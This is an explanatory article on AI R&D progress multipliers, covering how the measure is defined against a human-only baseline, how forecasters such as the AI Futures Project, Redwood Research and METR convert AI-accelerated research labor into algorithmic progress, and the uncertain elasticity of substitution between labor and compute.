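# AI research progress multipliers as a summary measure of automated research labor

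## What a progress multiplier is and who uses it

An AI R&D progress multiplier, or progress multiplier, is an estimate of how much faster AI research advances when AI systems do part of it. At a multiplier of 2, a company with AI assistance improves its algorithms as much in one week as its human researchers alone would in two. Forecasters use the number to predict when future AI systems will arrive, and AI developers include versions of it in their safety policies.

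Progress multipliers attract interest because AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, and better models should help more. METR (2025), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, noted that in some economic models this feedback loop compresses many years of progress into months, while other researchers doubt that the effect would be so large. A progress multiplier measures the strength of the loop at a particular time.

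### More compute and better algorithms

AI systems improve for two reasons. One is that developers use more computing power, or compute, to train them. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive within a few years, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, nearly seventy times as many.

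The other reason is algorithmic progress, which some authors call software progress. Researchers find ways to get more capability out of the same compute, either through better training methods or through changes of approach, such as the field's move from game-playing agents to large language models. The scenario attributes about half of current AI progress to algorithms.

The progress multiplier covers only this algorithmic half. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain in *Takeoff Forecast*, a companion paper to the scenario, that this is because a company can apply a better algorithm to its next model almost at once, whereas a better chip design takes a long time to reach mass production. So if AI speeds up its own development, the effect should appear in the algorithms first.

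Forecasters usually combine improvements in compute and algorithms into one unit, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In METR's example, a model is trained with twice the compute of its predecessor, on algorithms that need half the compute for the same performance, so effective compute increases fourfold. METR's full definition of the increase is how much more compute a team would have needed to match the newer model with the older algorithms, if it had about three months to adapt them to the larger scale.

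The multiplier is easier to define than to measure, because someone has to decide when two models built in different ways perform equally well. No single benchmark covers systems that are far apart in ability. Earlier researchers often compared how well models predict text, but that misses gains from later stages of training, including the training that produces reasoning models. METR resorted to imagining a panel of experts who judge each model's economic value.

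Algorithmic progress also takes compute, because researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's sketch of a typical month at a leading company, most of the compute goes to one large training run. Research teams divide the rest, called experiment compute, and each team does perhaps one small training run a week, after even smaller runs to catch bugs. An AI system that writes an experiment's code in a minute does not make the experiment itself run faster, so scarce experiment compute limits how much AI assistance can achieve.

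### How many weeks without AI equal one week with it?

Kokotajlo and Lifland define the multiplier by comparing two versions of the same leading AI project. One uses AI as normal to speed up its algorithmic work, and the other is not allowed to. Neither may significantly increase its training compute. The multiplier is the number of weeks it would take, without AI systems from after 2024, to match one week of algorithmic progress with them.

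The version without AI, called the human-only baseline, is hypothetical, so Kokotajlo and Lifland had to add rules about who works there and which AI tools it may keep.

A company that runs at a multiplier of 5 for a year makes as much algorithmic progress as human researchers alone would make in five years. At that rate, an advance that would have taken human researchers ten years takes the company two. The multiplier measures the speed of research, so a multiplier of 5 does not mean that models become five times as capable. If human researchers alone could keep halving the cost of training a given model every year, the company would halve it five times in one year, to one thirty-second of what it was.

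The multiplier measures the speed of AI-assisted research relative to human research, so it can stay constant while progress slows. *AI 2027* illustrates this with a multiplier of 100. If human research had halved the cost of training a GPT-4-class model every year, AI-assisted research would halve it every 3.65 days, but not for long. If human researchers would have run into diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years, the AI-assisted company would run into the same limits after roughly 18 to 37 days. Its progress could then become very slow with the multiplier still at 100, provided that human researchers at the same point would be 100 times slower.

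The multiplier also covers the entire research process, including time spent waiting for experiments to finish. A company whose engineers write code ten times as fast therefore has a multiplier well below 10, unless its research consisted entirely of coding.

### Where the term came from

Effective compute is older than the progress multiplier. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, includes a short history of the field that lists Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" as an early step. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train something comparable to a human brain, and counted expected algorithmic progress as extra training compute. Her model did not include AI speeding up AI research.

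Tom Davidson's 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, modeled how AI speeds up AI research. It split hardware and software research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it would take to go from automating 20 percent of them to automating all of them. In the model, the share of automated tasks and the available compute determine how quickly software improves, and better software then raises effective compute. The model therefore calculates the speedup from AI instead of relying on people's estimates of it.

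*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), a report for the research institute Epoch AI, draws on interviews with eight researchers from industry, nonprofit and academic laboratories about their daily work. They said that forming hypotheses is vital but quick, and that coding and debugging take most of the time. All eight expected engineering to drive automation over the next five years, but they differed widely on how much automation there would be. Owen asked which tasks would be automated and when, but did not ask for a single figure for the speed of progress.

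Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each of their colleagues, with every copy thinking 30 times as fast as a human, for 900 times the mental labor. The respondents guessed that overall AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast. Most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. Forethought acknowledged that five people recruited through the interviewers' own contacts are a weak basis for any estimate, and the respondents stressed how unsure they were.

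Kokotajlo and Lifland used these answers in their takeoff forecast of April 2025. That forecast and the scenario it supported made "progress multiplier" a common term. They gave each future milestone its own multiplier, from single digits for an AI that can do all the coding up to the thousands for superintelligence. By December 2025 the AI Futures Project was calling the same quantity "AI software R&D uplift". More people from the laboratories have also joined the debate about automated research. For *AI Researchers’ Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers, some of them at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

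### Dating future systems and triggering safeguards

In forecasting, the multiplier converts research time into calendar time. Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate how long human researchers alone would need to get from one milestone to the next with a fixed supply of chips. Then they estimate the multiplier at each milestone and simulate the progress between them, with the multiplier rising along the way. Research that would take humans alone a long time can then take only months, so the forecast is sensitive to the multiplier. When their group, the AI Futures Project, rebuilt its model in 2025, the forecast date for an AI that outperforms the best human coders moved, on its median settings, from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from assigning a smaller effect to AI assistance in the period before that milestone.

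Developers want such a number for a different reason. METR reports that developers have identified the automation of AI research as a capability to monitor, because a sudden jump in the pace of progress could have enormous consequences for national security and society. A company that tried to list every skill that would make such a jump possible would probably miss some, but a limit on the pace itself applies however the acceleration comes about. Anthropic, for instance, uses a doubling of its overall pace of progress as a threshold when it assesses the risk from automated research.

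A progress multiplier is useful for both forecasting and policy because it is expressed in time. A forecaster can divide a projected timeline by it, and a policymaker can set a limit on it, without having to determine which research tasks AI performs or how well. But nobody can observe the multiplier directly, because a company sees only the progress it made with AI and has to guess how much it would have made without it.

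The two uses also tend to involve different quantities. The multiplier in *AI 2027* counts only algorithmic progress, while Anthropic's threshold refers to the overall pace of AI progress.

### Labor speedup, progress multiplier and overall speedup

People who say that AI makes a company "four times as productive" may mean any of three things.

A quoted multiplier may refer to labor. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, defines serial labor acceleration as how many times faster all employees would have to work at everything they do, including meetings and thinking, for the company to be indifferent to losing its AI tools. The measure covers the employees but not the chips they share.

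The progress multiplier is smaller than the labor acceleration because it also accounts for limited experiment compute. If everyone works four times as fast while experiment compute stays the same, the staff has four times as many ideas to test on the same hardware. Redwood Research's best guess is that a labor acceleration of 4 then yields a progress multiplier of about 2.15, although it considers a considerably higher or lower figure plausible.

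The overall AI progress speedup is smaller still, because it includes the growth of training compute, which AI researchers do not accelerate directly. Suppose that in an ordinary year training compute triples and better algorithms are worth another tripling. Effective compute then grows ninefold, or two triplings. At a progress multiplier of 5, algorithms contribute five triplings in a year and training compute still contributes one. The total is six triplings instead of two, so overall AI progress is three times as fast.

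The overall speedup depends on the share of AI progress that comes from algorithms, and estimates of that share differ. *AI 2027* puts it at half. Redwood Research puts it at two thirds, which turns its multiplier of 2.15 into an overall speedup of about 1.75. For large multipliers, Kokotajlo and Lifland simply take the overall speedup to be about half the software speedup. They applied this shortcut in reverse to the Forethought interviews, doubling the researchers' answers because those were guesses about the pace of all AI progress. The shortcut fails for small multipliers. Halving a multiplier of 1.5 would give a slowdown, while the full calculation, with algorithms contributing half, gives an overall speedup of 1.25.

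Inconsistent terms make all this harder to follow. The AI Futures Project now calls the progress multiplier "AI software R&D uplift", while Kwa (2026) uses "researcher uplift" to mean serial labor acceleration. Careful definitions do not always prevent confusion. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 forecasters with strong track records how likely it was that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much within two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, an overall speedup of 3. The median answers were 20 percent for the experts and 8 percent for the forecasters, but some participants' written reasoning suggested that they had understood the concepts differently.

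The same confusion affects how people read Anthropic's threshold. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, takes the doubling to exclude growth in training compute, and calculates that Anthropic's staff would have to be about 3.5 times as fast to reach it. Redwood Research takes the doubling to cover all AI progress, and gets about 5.3 times. Both use the same formula and constants to calculate algorithmic progress from labor, so the difference comes entirely from what each thinks is supposed to double.

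## Defining the human-only baseline

A progress multiplier compares a real laboratory with a hypothetical human-only one, so its value depends on what forecasters assume about the hypothetical one. Kokotajlo and Lifland set out their rules for defining it in an appendix to their takeoff forecast. They concede that the rules seem inelegant and invite better ones, but most of the existing rules are needed to keep the multiplier from giving misleading results.

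### Which AI may the baseline use?

The strictest baseline allows no AI at all, and the scenario *AI 2027* uses it in its short explanation of the term. The takeoff forecast bars only AI systems from after 2024, so researchers in its baseline keep the chatbots and coding tools they had by then. A 2020 cutoff would be close to having no AI, since ChatGPT was released in late 2022.

A later cutoff for the AI tools allowed in the baseline gives a lower multiplier. Suppose a company's present AI makes its algorithmic research 1.32 times as fast as it would be with no AI, and 2024 tools alone would make it 1.1 times as fast. The multiplier is 1.32 against a no-AI baseline and 1.2 (1.32 / 1.1) against a baseline with 2024 tools. This difference hardly matters for a forecast multiplier of 25, which is a rough guess, but it matters a lot for a present-day estimate, because the measured gain drops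 from 32 to 20 percent even though the company and its AI are the same.

Few people at an AI company can confidently say how fast they would work with no AI at all, and it gets harder as they forget what that was like. A baseline that allows AI tools up to a recent cutoff is easier to picture, but the multiplier then leaves out whatever those older tools contribute. In either case the date has to stay fixed. If forecasters moved it forward every year, the multiplier would include only the latest year's gain.

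The human-only baseline still includes some AI, because AI is what the researchers study. A laboratory that could not run language models could not test changes to them, so comparing against it would greatly exaggerate AI's contribution. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore let AI play what they call a static role in the baseline. Researchers may run experiments on models, use them to generate synthetic training data, and distill a large model into a smaller one by training the small one to imitate it. They may not use AI to improve the training process or to suggest, rank, or carry out experiments. The multiplier then counts only AI's help with the kinds of work that human researchers do today.

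The boundary is sometimes unclear. A model that writes practice problems for its successor in a pipeline built by engineers has a static role, unless it also redesigns the pipeline to improve the problems. But a stronger model may write better problems even if nobody changes the pipeline. If the baseline laboratory is allowed to use the stronger model for this, both laboratories benefit equally and the multiplier does not include the gain, although it is a real way in which AI improves AI.

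### Compute and staff in the imagined laboratory

The multiplier is supposed to measure algorithmic progress alone, so neither laboratory may gain an advantage by buying chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest limiting growth in both computing power and the size of the largest training run to about 1 percent. They allow this small increase so that researchers can try out improved algorithms.

They also admit that the restriction may be too harsh and that a clean line is hard to draw. An objection they discuss elsewhere in the forecast shows why. Some critics think that much algorithmic progress consists of adapting methods to more compute. If the critics are right, a laboratory with frozen compute soon runs out of the most productive kind of research, with or without AI, and a multiplier measured under the cap is a poor guide to companies whose compute keeps growing. METR's definition of effective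 compute allows some time for such adaptation.

For the baseline, Kokotajlo and Lifland use the staff and compute that OpenBrain, the fictional leading company in their scenario, would have if its growth had continued on trend and nobody had automated any research. A more intuitive baseline for staff would be the company's present researchers without their AI tools.

The human-only baseline does not use a company's present staff, because it would then change whenever the company hired or fired people. For example, a company might have 1,000 researchers who, without AI, would halve the cost of training a given model twice a year. With AI the company halves it ten times a year, so the multiplier is 5. AI now does most of the work, and the company dismisses 750 researchers. Its pace falls to nine halvings a year. The remaining 250 researchers would manage only one a year without AI, so the multiplier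 against present staff rises from 5 to 9, even though the company has slowed down and its AI has not changed.

Extra chips would have a similar effect. AI systems are better than humans at using very large amounts of compute, so a company's multiplier would rise if it received a big delivery of chips, without any change to its AI.

Under the projected-trend rule, neither event matters. The two imagined laboratories have the same projected staff and compute, and differ only in that one may use the AI whose effect the forecaster is estimating. If the projected staff is larger than the company's actual staff, the forecaster allows the new people time to learn how the company and its AI systems work. The rule applies to every company. To find the multiplier of a competitor's AI, the forecaster imagines that AI in a laboratory of OpenBrain's size, so that differences in laboratory size don't distort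 the comparison.

With this baseline, the multiplier no longer describes any actual company. Kokotajlo and Lifland warn against reading it as a multiplier on the human labor of the time, and they are unsure whether they made the right tradeoff. Their rule seems right for comparing AI systems, and for forecasts that need one stable value for each milestone. It suits an outside auditor much less, because an auditor wants to know how much faster a particular company is moving with the people and chips it has. The trend also becomes harder to project over time. Companies hire researchers and buy chips partly because their AI products make money, so by 2027 or 2028, estimating how many people they would have employed if AI had never helped with research will take a lot of guesswork.

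### Comparing with the same laboratory or with the past

Kokotajlo and Lifland use a counterfactual baseline, the same laboratory at the same time without AI assistance. Other forecasters use a historical baseline and compare the present pace with that of an earlier period. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* notes that estimates of progress in the first year after full automation of AI research often use earlier years of human research as the baseline.

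The two baselines agree only if human researchers alone would be as fast now as they were then. The invented cases below show how the baselines differ otherwise. Pace is the number of times per year a laboratory halves the cost of training a given model.

| | Pace in 2018–2024, humans only | Pace now, humans only | Pace now, with AI | Counterfactual multiplier | Historical multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
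| Staff and compute have grown | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Staff and compute have grown, AI is no help | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| No growth, and good ideas have become scarcer | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the top row, the laboratory has hired people and bought chips since 2024, which would have raised its pace by 50 percent without any AI. The historical multiplier wrongly includes that gain in AI's contribution. In the middle row, AI contributes nothing, but the historical multiplier still shows a 50 percent speedup. The error is reversed in the bottom row, where AI doubles the pace of research but research has become twice as hard, so the historical multiplier shows no speedup.

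People can check the historical baseline, which is a large advantage. Researchers can compare later models with the record of 2018 to 2024, whereas nobody will ever observe the laboratory without AI. The historical baseline therefore suits forecasting questions that someone must eventually settle, such as METR's question about a threefold speedup.

METR's question covers growth in training compute as well as better algorithms, so a burst of spending on chips could in principle produce a "yes" with little help from AI researchers. Both groups of forecasters considered a large acceleration in physical compute unlikely and thought that improvements made after the main training run were the most likely to speed up. The more serious risk is that slower compute growth hides a real speedup from AI. METR points out that maintaining even the current pace requires a level of investment that may prove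 unsustainable. Suppose that compute and algorithms each contributed one tripling of effective compute a year in the reference period. If compute growth later drops to half a tripling while AI assistance raises the algorithmic part to one and a half, the total is still two triplings. The historical speedup is then 1, even though AI has made algorithmic research 50 percent faster than in the reference period.

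The counterfactual baseline is better for measuring what AI contributes, while the historical baseline is better for estimating how little time governments and companies have to react. Developers who write a speedup into a safety policy face the same choice, since they have to state the comparison period.

### Speed at one moment and speed over several years

Forecasters also need to specify the period over which they measure the speedup. An instantaneous multiplier measures how much faster research is going at a given moment because of AI, while a sustained speedup measures how much more progress a laboratory has made over a longer period, such as two years, than it would have made at some reference pace.

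One prominent forecast mistakenly treated a multiplier of 2 as a doubling of the rate of software progress. The forecast's original model was built to predict when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that matches the best human coder while being faster and cheaper. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland, whose group made the forecast, says this was wrong because diminishing returns slow progress even when the multiplier stays the same.

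Lifland gives the extreme case of an AI with a multiplier of one million that works close to the physical limits of algorithmic efficiency. It makes very little progress because hardly any is left to make, but the same AI would speed up progress enormously if it were brought back to the present. This is why AXRP's guest warns against comparing multipliers across dates. A multiplier of 3 in 2028 need not mean faster progress than a multiplier of 2 in 2026.

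The definition in weeks avoids this mistake if applied literally, because the multiplier then depends on how long humans alone would need to make the same progress from the same starting point. Suppose that human researchers alone would halve a model's training cost once in the next year, but only three times in the next five years, as ideas run out. A company with a constant multiplier of 5 would achieve those three halvings in one year. That is only three times the progress humans would have made in that year, but the multiplier is still 5 because the company did five years' work. Multiplying the present human pace by five would predict five halvings, which is the mistake in the old model. Over a single week the two calculations give almost the same answer, because conditions hardly change.

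Kokotajlo and Lifland deliberately left diminishing returns out of the multiplier. They wanted to isolate AI's effect on the speed of algorithmic research, and they noticed that any obvious correction would depend heavily on the scale used to measure progress. If a measure of efficiency goes from 100 to 200 in one year and from 200 to 300 in the next, progress is steady when measured in points but slowing when measured in doublings. There is no neutral way to decide which should count as constant speed.

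Diminishing returns enter their takeoff forecast through the human-only years instead, the time human researchers alone would need to get from one milestone to the next. If ideas become harder to find, this number goes up. Dividing it by the multiplier is then valid because both refer to the same stage of research. For the step from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, Lifland recalls rough figures of about three human-only years and a multiplier of 5, which gives three fifths of a year. He thinks the method's weakness is that it is hard to know how to ask anyone for the human-only years. The method makes the multiplier easier to estimate, but the forecast then also depends on the human-only years, which are even harder to estimate.

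Such a number isn't necessary for METR's question, which is directly about progress sustained over two years. A company would probably not meet that condition if its multiplier reached 10 for a month and then fell back, or if it made a single breakthrough followed by a long lull.

### When AI pursues different research

The definition assumes that AI and human researchers would pursue the same research and differ only in speed. A company with a huge supply of AI labor would probably choose different projects. Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves expect it to invest more in research that needs little compute, such as elaborate scaffolds (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks), and to make rapid progress in machine learning theory and in understanding how models work.

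After a year, the AI-assisted company and the human-only laboratory may have improved different things. If a week with AI yields scaffold improvements that would have taken humans eight weeks, but only a week and a half of human progress in the efficiency of large training runs, the multiplier could be anywhere between 1.5 and 8, depending on how much weight each kind of progress gets. Kokotajlo and Lifland tell readers to reduce such differences to a single dimension for simplicity, but give no weights for doing so.

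This simplification is tolerable for present-day AI, which mostly helps researchers do what they had already planned. It gets worse as AI labor becomes abundant, because research priorities should shift the most then. Measuring AI only on the projects that humans would have chosen probably underestimates its effect, since a company that changes its agenda presumably does so because the new one yields more progress. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model does not include this shift either. Lifland cited the shift and the automation of hardware research among his main reasons for expecting a somewhat faster takeoff than the model predicts. He put the chance of going from full automation of coding to superintelligence in under a year at 30 percent, compared with the model's 26 percent.

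### Discoveries that humans would never make

The other problem is that the multiplier could be infinite. Sufficiently advanced AI might make discoveries that human civilization would never make, just as humans have made discoveries that chimpanzees never could. No number of weeks of human-only research would then match one week of research with that AI.

The multiplier in the *AI 2027* scenario keeps rising after superintelligence arrives and reaches 1,000,000 by 2035. In the takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland say they are not sure how to handle infinite speedups conceptually. They suggest reading a figure like 1,000,000 as a kind of average. AI would be 1,000 times as fast as humans in some fields, far faster in others, and infinitely faster in enough fields to bring the overall figure to a million.

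This does not work as arithmetic, because an ordinary average that includes an infinite value is infinite. One could instead average the time AI needs for each year of human research, counting fields beyond human reach as taking no time. That average is finite, but if AI is 1,000 times as fast as humans in all the other fields, the multiplier reaches a million only when 99.9 percent of fields are beyond human reach. It is better to take the million to mean "far beyond human research" than to treat it as a measurement.

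The definition partly handles discoveries that humans would never make, though Kokotajlo and Lifland do not explain this. It compares amounts of progress, and progress here means getting more capability from the same compute. Such a discovery therefore leaves the multiplier finite if humans could have reached the same capability another way. The multiplier becomes infinite only if human researchers could never reach that capability with the compute they have, however long they worked.

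Even then, the calendar forecast might be valid in principle, because the forecaster divides the human-only years by the multiplier and both would grow together. In practice, nobody can estimate either number at that point. The last step in the takeoff forecast goes from an AI vastly better than the best human AI researchers to one vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The median estimate for this step is 95 human-only years, with an 80 percent interval from 2.4 years to one million. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the upper end is probably too high.

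Kokotajlo and Lifland's best guess is still that the multiplier will eventually get much higher than 1,000. Their argument rests on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. In their small survey of researchers at frontier AI companies, the best researchers at a company had about three times the taste of the median ones, and Kokotajlo and Lifland see no sign that the best humans are near a ceiling. They speculate that a vastly larger human population would include someone with about ten times the taste of today's best researchers, and that AI could go further because human brains are only a tiny part of the range of possible minds. This makes a high ceiling plausible, but they admit that the steps beyond the human range rest on analogy, and the argument gives no reason to expect 1,000,000 specifically.

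Little effort went into estimating where the multiplier levels off, because the story would be much the same if it stopped rising at 1,000. That is a fair reason to leave the figure rough, since a company that does a thousand years of human research in one year has far outpaced human researchers by any standard. Readers also lose little by ignoring the difference between multipliers in the thousands and multipliers in the millions.

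## Converting faster research labor into faster progress

Most estimates of a progress multiplier start with a measure of how much AI helps a company's staff and convert it into a measure of progress. The conversion needs a formula for how labor and experiment compute together produce algorithmic progress, and an adjustment for the AI progress that comes from larger training runs. Errors can also enter before the conversion, because people measure AI's help with labor in several ways and only one of them fits the formula.

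### Four measures of AI's help with labor

Redwood Research distinguishes four measures that people might mean when they talk about AI's effect on productivity. These measures can differ widely. Suppose every employee at a company works 40 hours a week. They spend 30 hours on planning, meetings and studying results, where AI doesn't help. In the other ten, they direct AI systems to write code, tests and charts that would take a person 90 hours to produce by hand. Much of this output is only nice to have, and nobody would have produced it without AI. The employees judge all of it to be worth about 20 hours of their ordinary work.

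| Measure | Question it answers | Answer at the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of work done by AI | What share of the work do AI systems do? | 75 percent (90 of 120 hours) |
| Current work acceleration | How many times longer would last week's work take without AI? | 3 (120 hours instead of 40) |
| Parallel labor acceleration | How many times larger would the staff have to be, without AI, to be equally useful? | about 1.6 |
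| Serial labor acceleration | How many times faster would the staff have to work, without AI, to be equally useful? | 1.25 (50 hours of ordinary work in 40) |

A company that would trade its AI for staff who worked 25 percent faster could still report that AI does 75 percent of its work, which suggests that it is running four times as fast. The fraction is also hard to define, because people spend time gathering the background they need to instruct an AI system, and it is unclear how to count that time. A company can avoid this problem by reporting the share of its code written by AI, but that is a different measure.

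Current work acceleration is too high here because it is calculated from the tasks employees did last week. Many of those tasks were worth doing only because AI made them quick, and without AI the employees would have spent the time on something better. If every hour of AI output had been worth an hour of ordinary work, the serial acceleration would also have been 3. The gap between the two measures therefore depends on the value of the extra work, which time logs don't record.

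The parallel figure rests on the assumption that four times the staff is worth as much as the same staff working twice as fast. The true ratio is unknown, but multiplying staff helps less than multiplying speed by the same factor, because people duplicate each other's work, have to coordinate, and can't start some research steps until a colleague has finished another. Economic models of research include a penalty for this, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls the stepping-on-toes parameter.

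Redwood Research's conversion formula takes serial labor acceleration as its input. A company that instead entered its current work acceleration of 3 would get a progress multiplier of 1.8, when the correct value is 1.13.

### A formula for labor and compute

A production function states how much output a given amount of each input yields. Here the output is the pace of algorithmic progress, and the inputs are research labor and experiment compute. Redwood Research starts from a simple case. If everyone at a company works X times as fast and the company also has X times the experiment compute, research goes X times as fast. The harder question is what happens when only the labor speeds up, and Redwood Research's answer is:

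progress = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Each quantity is a multiple of what the company would have without AI. AI assistance speeds up the staff but adds no chips, so compute stays at 1 and the multiplier is labor^0.55. An exponent of 0.55 means that 1 percent more labor gives about 0.55 percent more progress. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. With this exponent, more labor always increases progress, but each doubling of labor multiplies progress by only about 1.46.

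Like the multiplier, the formula leaves out diminishing returns. It also treats more chips as equivalent to faster chips, although an experiment that has to run in sequence can't make full use of extra chips. Redwood Research thinks the difference is small in practice.

The second step accounts for training compute. Redwood Research attributes two thirds of progress to algorithms, so the overall speedup is 2/3 × multiplier + 1/3.

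| Serial labor acceleration | Progress multiplier | Overall AI progress speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.7 |

The exponents are judgment calls, and Redwood Research also finds labor exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The same labor acceleration of 4 would give a multiplier of 1.5 and an overall speedup of 1.3 with an exponent of 0.3, or a multiplier of 2.6 and an overall speedup of 2.1 with an exponent of 0.7.

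One way to estimate the exponent is from spending. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that a company that minimizes its costs spends on each input in proportion to its contribution, so labor's exponent should equal labor's share of the research budget. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. An exponent of one third would turn a labor acceleration of 4 into a multiplier of 1.6, near the bottom of Redwood Research's range. But budgets reflect only what companies believe researchers and chips are worth. If a company wants to hire more good researchers but can't find them, its salary share understates labor's contribution.

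### How much of AI progress comes from algorithms?

The two-thirds share in the second step is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues collect three estimates of how quickly algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability. The estimate for the main training run alone is a factor of 3 per year, and the two for the whole development process are 3.5 and 10. Over the same period, training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 per year. The two kinds of growth multiply, so their shares are proportional to their logarithms. These figures imply that algorithms account for between about 40 and 60 percent of progress. At 40 percent, a labor acceleration of 4 raises overall progress by a factor of about 1.5, and at 60 percent by about 1.7.

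The second step also assumes that better algorithms and larger training runs contribute independently, but Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence against this. In the study they cite, algorithms for the main training run improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale and only 1.5 at small scale, so part of algorithmic progress seems to consist of methods that help only in large training runs.

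They illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. Suppose the two have so far grown in step, and AI then triples the pace of algorithmic research. Efficiency moves ahead of training compute, but the surplus has no effect, so models improve as fast as before. The progress multiplier would be 3 and the overall speedup 1. The real dependence is probably much weaker, but any dependence of this kind means the table above overstates the overall speedup.

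### When more labor stops helping

Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, enough labor could make up for any shortage of chips. Many people who work on AI doubt this, because past some point extra researchers may have nothing to do except wait for experiments.

Economists describe this possibility with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, function. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. If it is 0.5 and wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs raises its compute per researcher by about 0.5 percent. The inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1, so a company can replace a scarce one with an abundant one. They are complements if it is below 1, and the scarce input limits output. Cobb-Douglas is the special case in which the elasticity is 1.

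With an elasticity of 0.5 and Redwood Research's weights, the CES function becomes:

progress = 1 / (0.55 / labor + 0.45 / compute)

A labor acceleration of 4 now gives 1 / (0.1375 + 0.45), or 1.7. As labor grows without limit, the first term in the denominator approaches zero and the multiplier approaches its ceiling of 1 / 0.45, about 2.2. Training compute dilutes this further, so the overall speedup never exceeds about 1.8.

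Most of the dispute is about elasticities between 0.5 and 1. The table shows the progress multiplier for four elasticity values, using the same weights for each.

| Elasticity of substitution | Labor × 2 | Labor × 4 | Labor × 10 | Labor × 30 | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 6.5 | no limit |
| 0.83 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.9 | 54 |
| 0.71 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 7.4 |
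| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

For a labor acceleration of 4 or less, the choice of function has little effect on the progress multiplier, and uncertainty about the exponent matters more. For the systems in takeoff forecasts, which would multiply research labor by hundreds or thousands, the progress multiplier depends almost entirely on the elasticity. Redwood Research trusts its formula only up to a labor acceleration of about 30, where the highest multiplier in the table is already three times the lowest.

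Functions of this kind are also static. As *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* points out, they relate a period's inputs to its output, so they can't show by themselves whether progress will keep accelerating. A static function is enough for the conversion because a progress multiplier describes a single moment.

### Do compute and labor replace each other?

Researchers have no good measurement of the elasticity for AI research, so some borrow estimates from other industries. Epoch AI took an estimate of 0.7 for labor and capital in US manufacturing and concluded that limited compute would soon stop any runaway progress that came from software alone. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reconstructs the argument and finds that, with equal weights on labor and compute, an elasticity of 0.7 would cap progress at about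 six times its present pace. The other economic estimates it mentions imply caps between about 2 and 100 times the present pace.

Forethought doubts that these estimates carry over to AI research. They usually come from settings in which the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labor by many powers of ten. They measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. AI researchers can also run smaller experiments, an option with no equivalent in a washing machine factory. Finally, estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because companies eventually find production methods that suit their more abundant input. Forethought suspects that a laboratory full of fast AI researchers would reorganize in days or weeks.

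Forethought's own best guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. That range rests largely on the judgment that a cap on the pace of progress below ten times the present rate is implausible, given the many ways abundant labor could save compute. A skeptic who believes in a low cap would reject this premise, and Forethought allows that the skeptic's position may be worth developing. The objections to the manufacturing figures are stronger than the case for any particular replacement.

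The most direct evidence comes from AI companies. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. A company that responds by shifting its spending heavily toward chips must find them a good replacement for people. Whitfill and Wu therefore compared each company's compute per employee with the ratio of wages to compute prices, and the slope is the elasticity.

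Whitfill and Wu first estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor at 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes and would rule out any cap on progress. They then replaced chips with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run. Experiments close to the scale of the largest models take more chips as models grow, so a company's supply of experiments may not grow even when its supply of chips does. With this change, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labor brings no extra progress unless the number of experiments grows with it.

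The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions, and Whitfill and Wu prefer neither. Their data on chips are better, but if chips were the right thing to count, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the result. Instead, it reversed the result.

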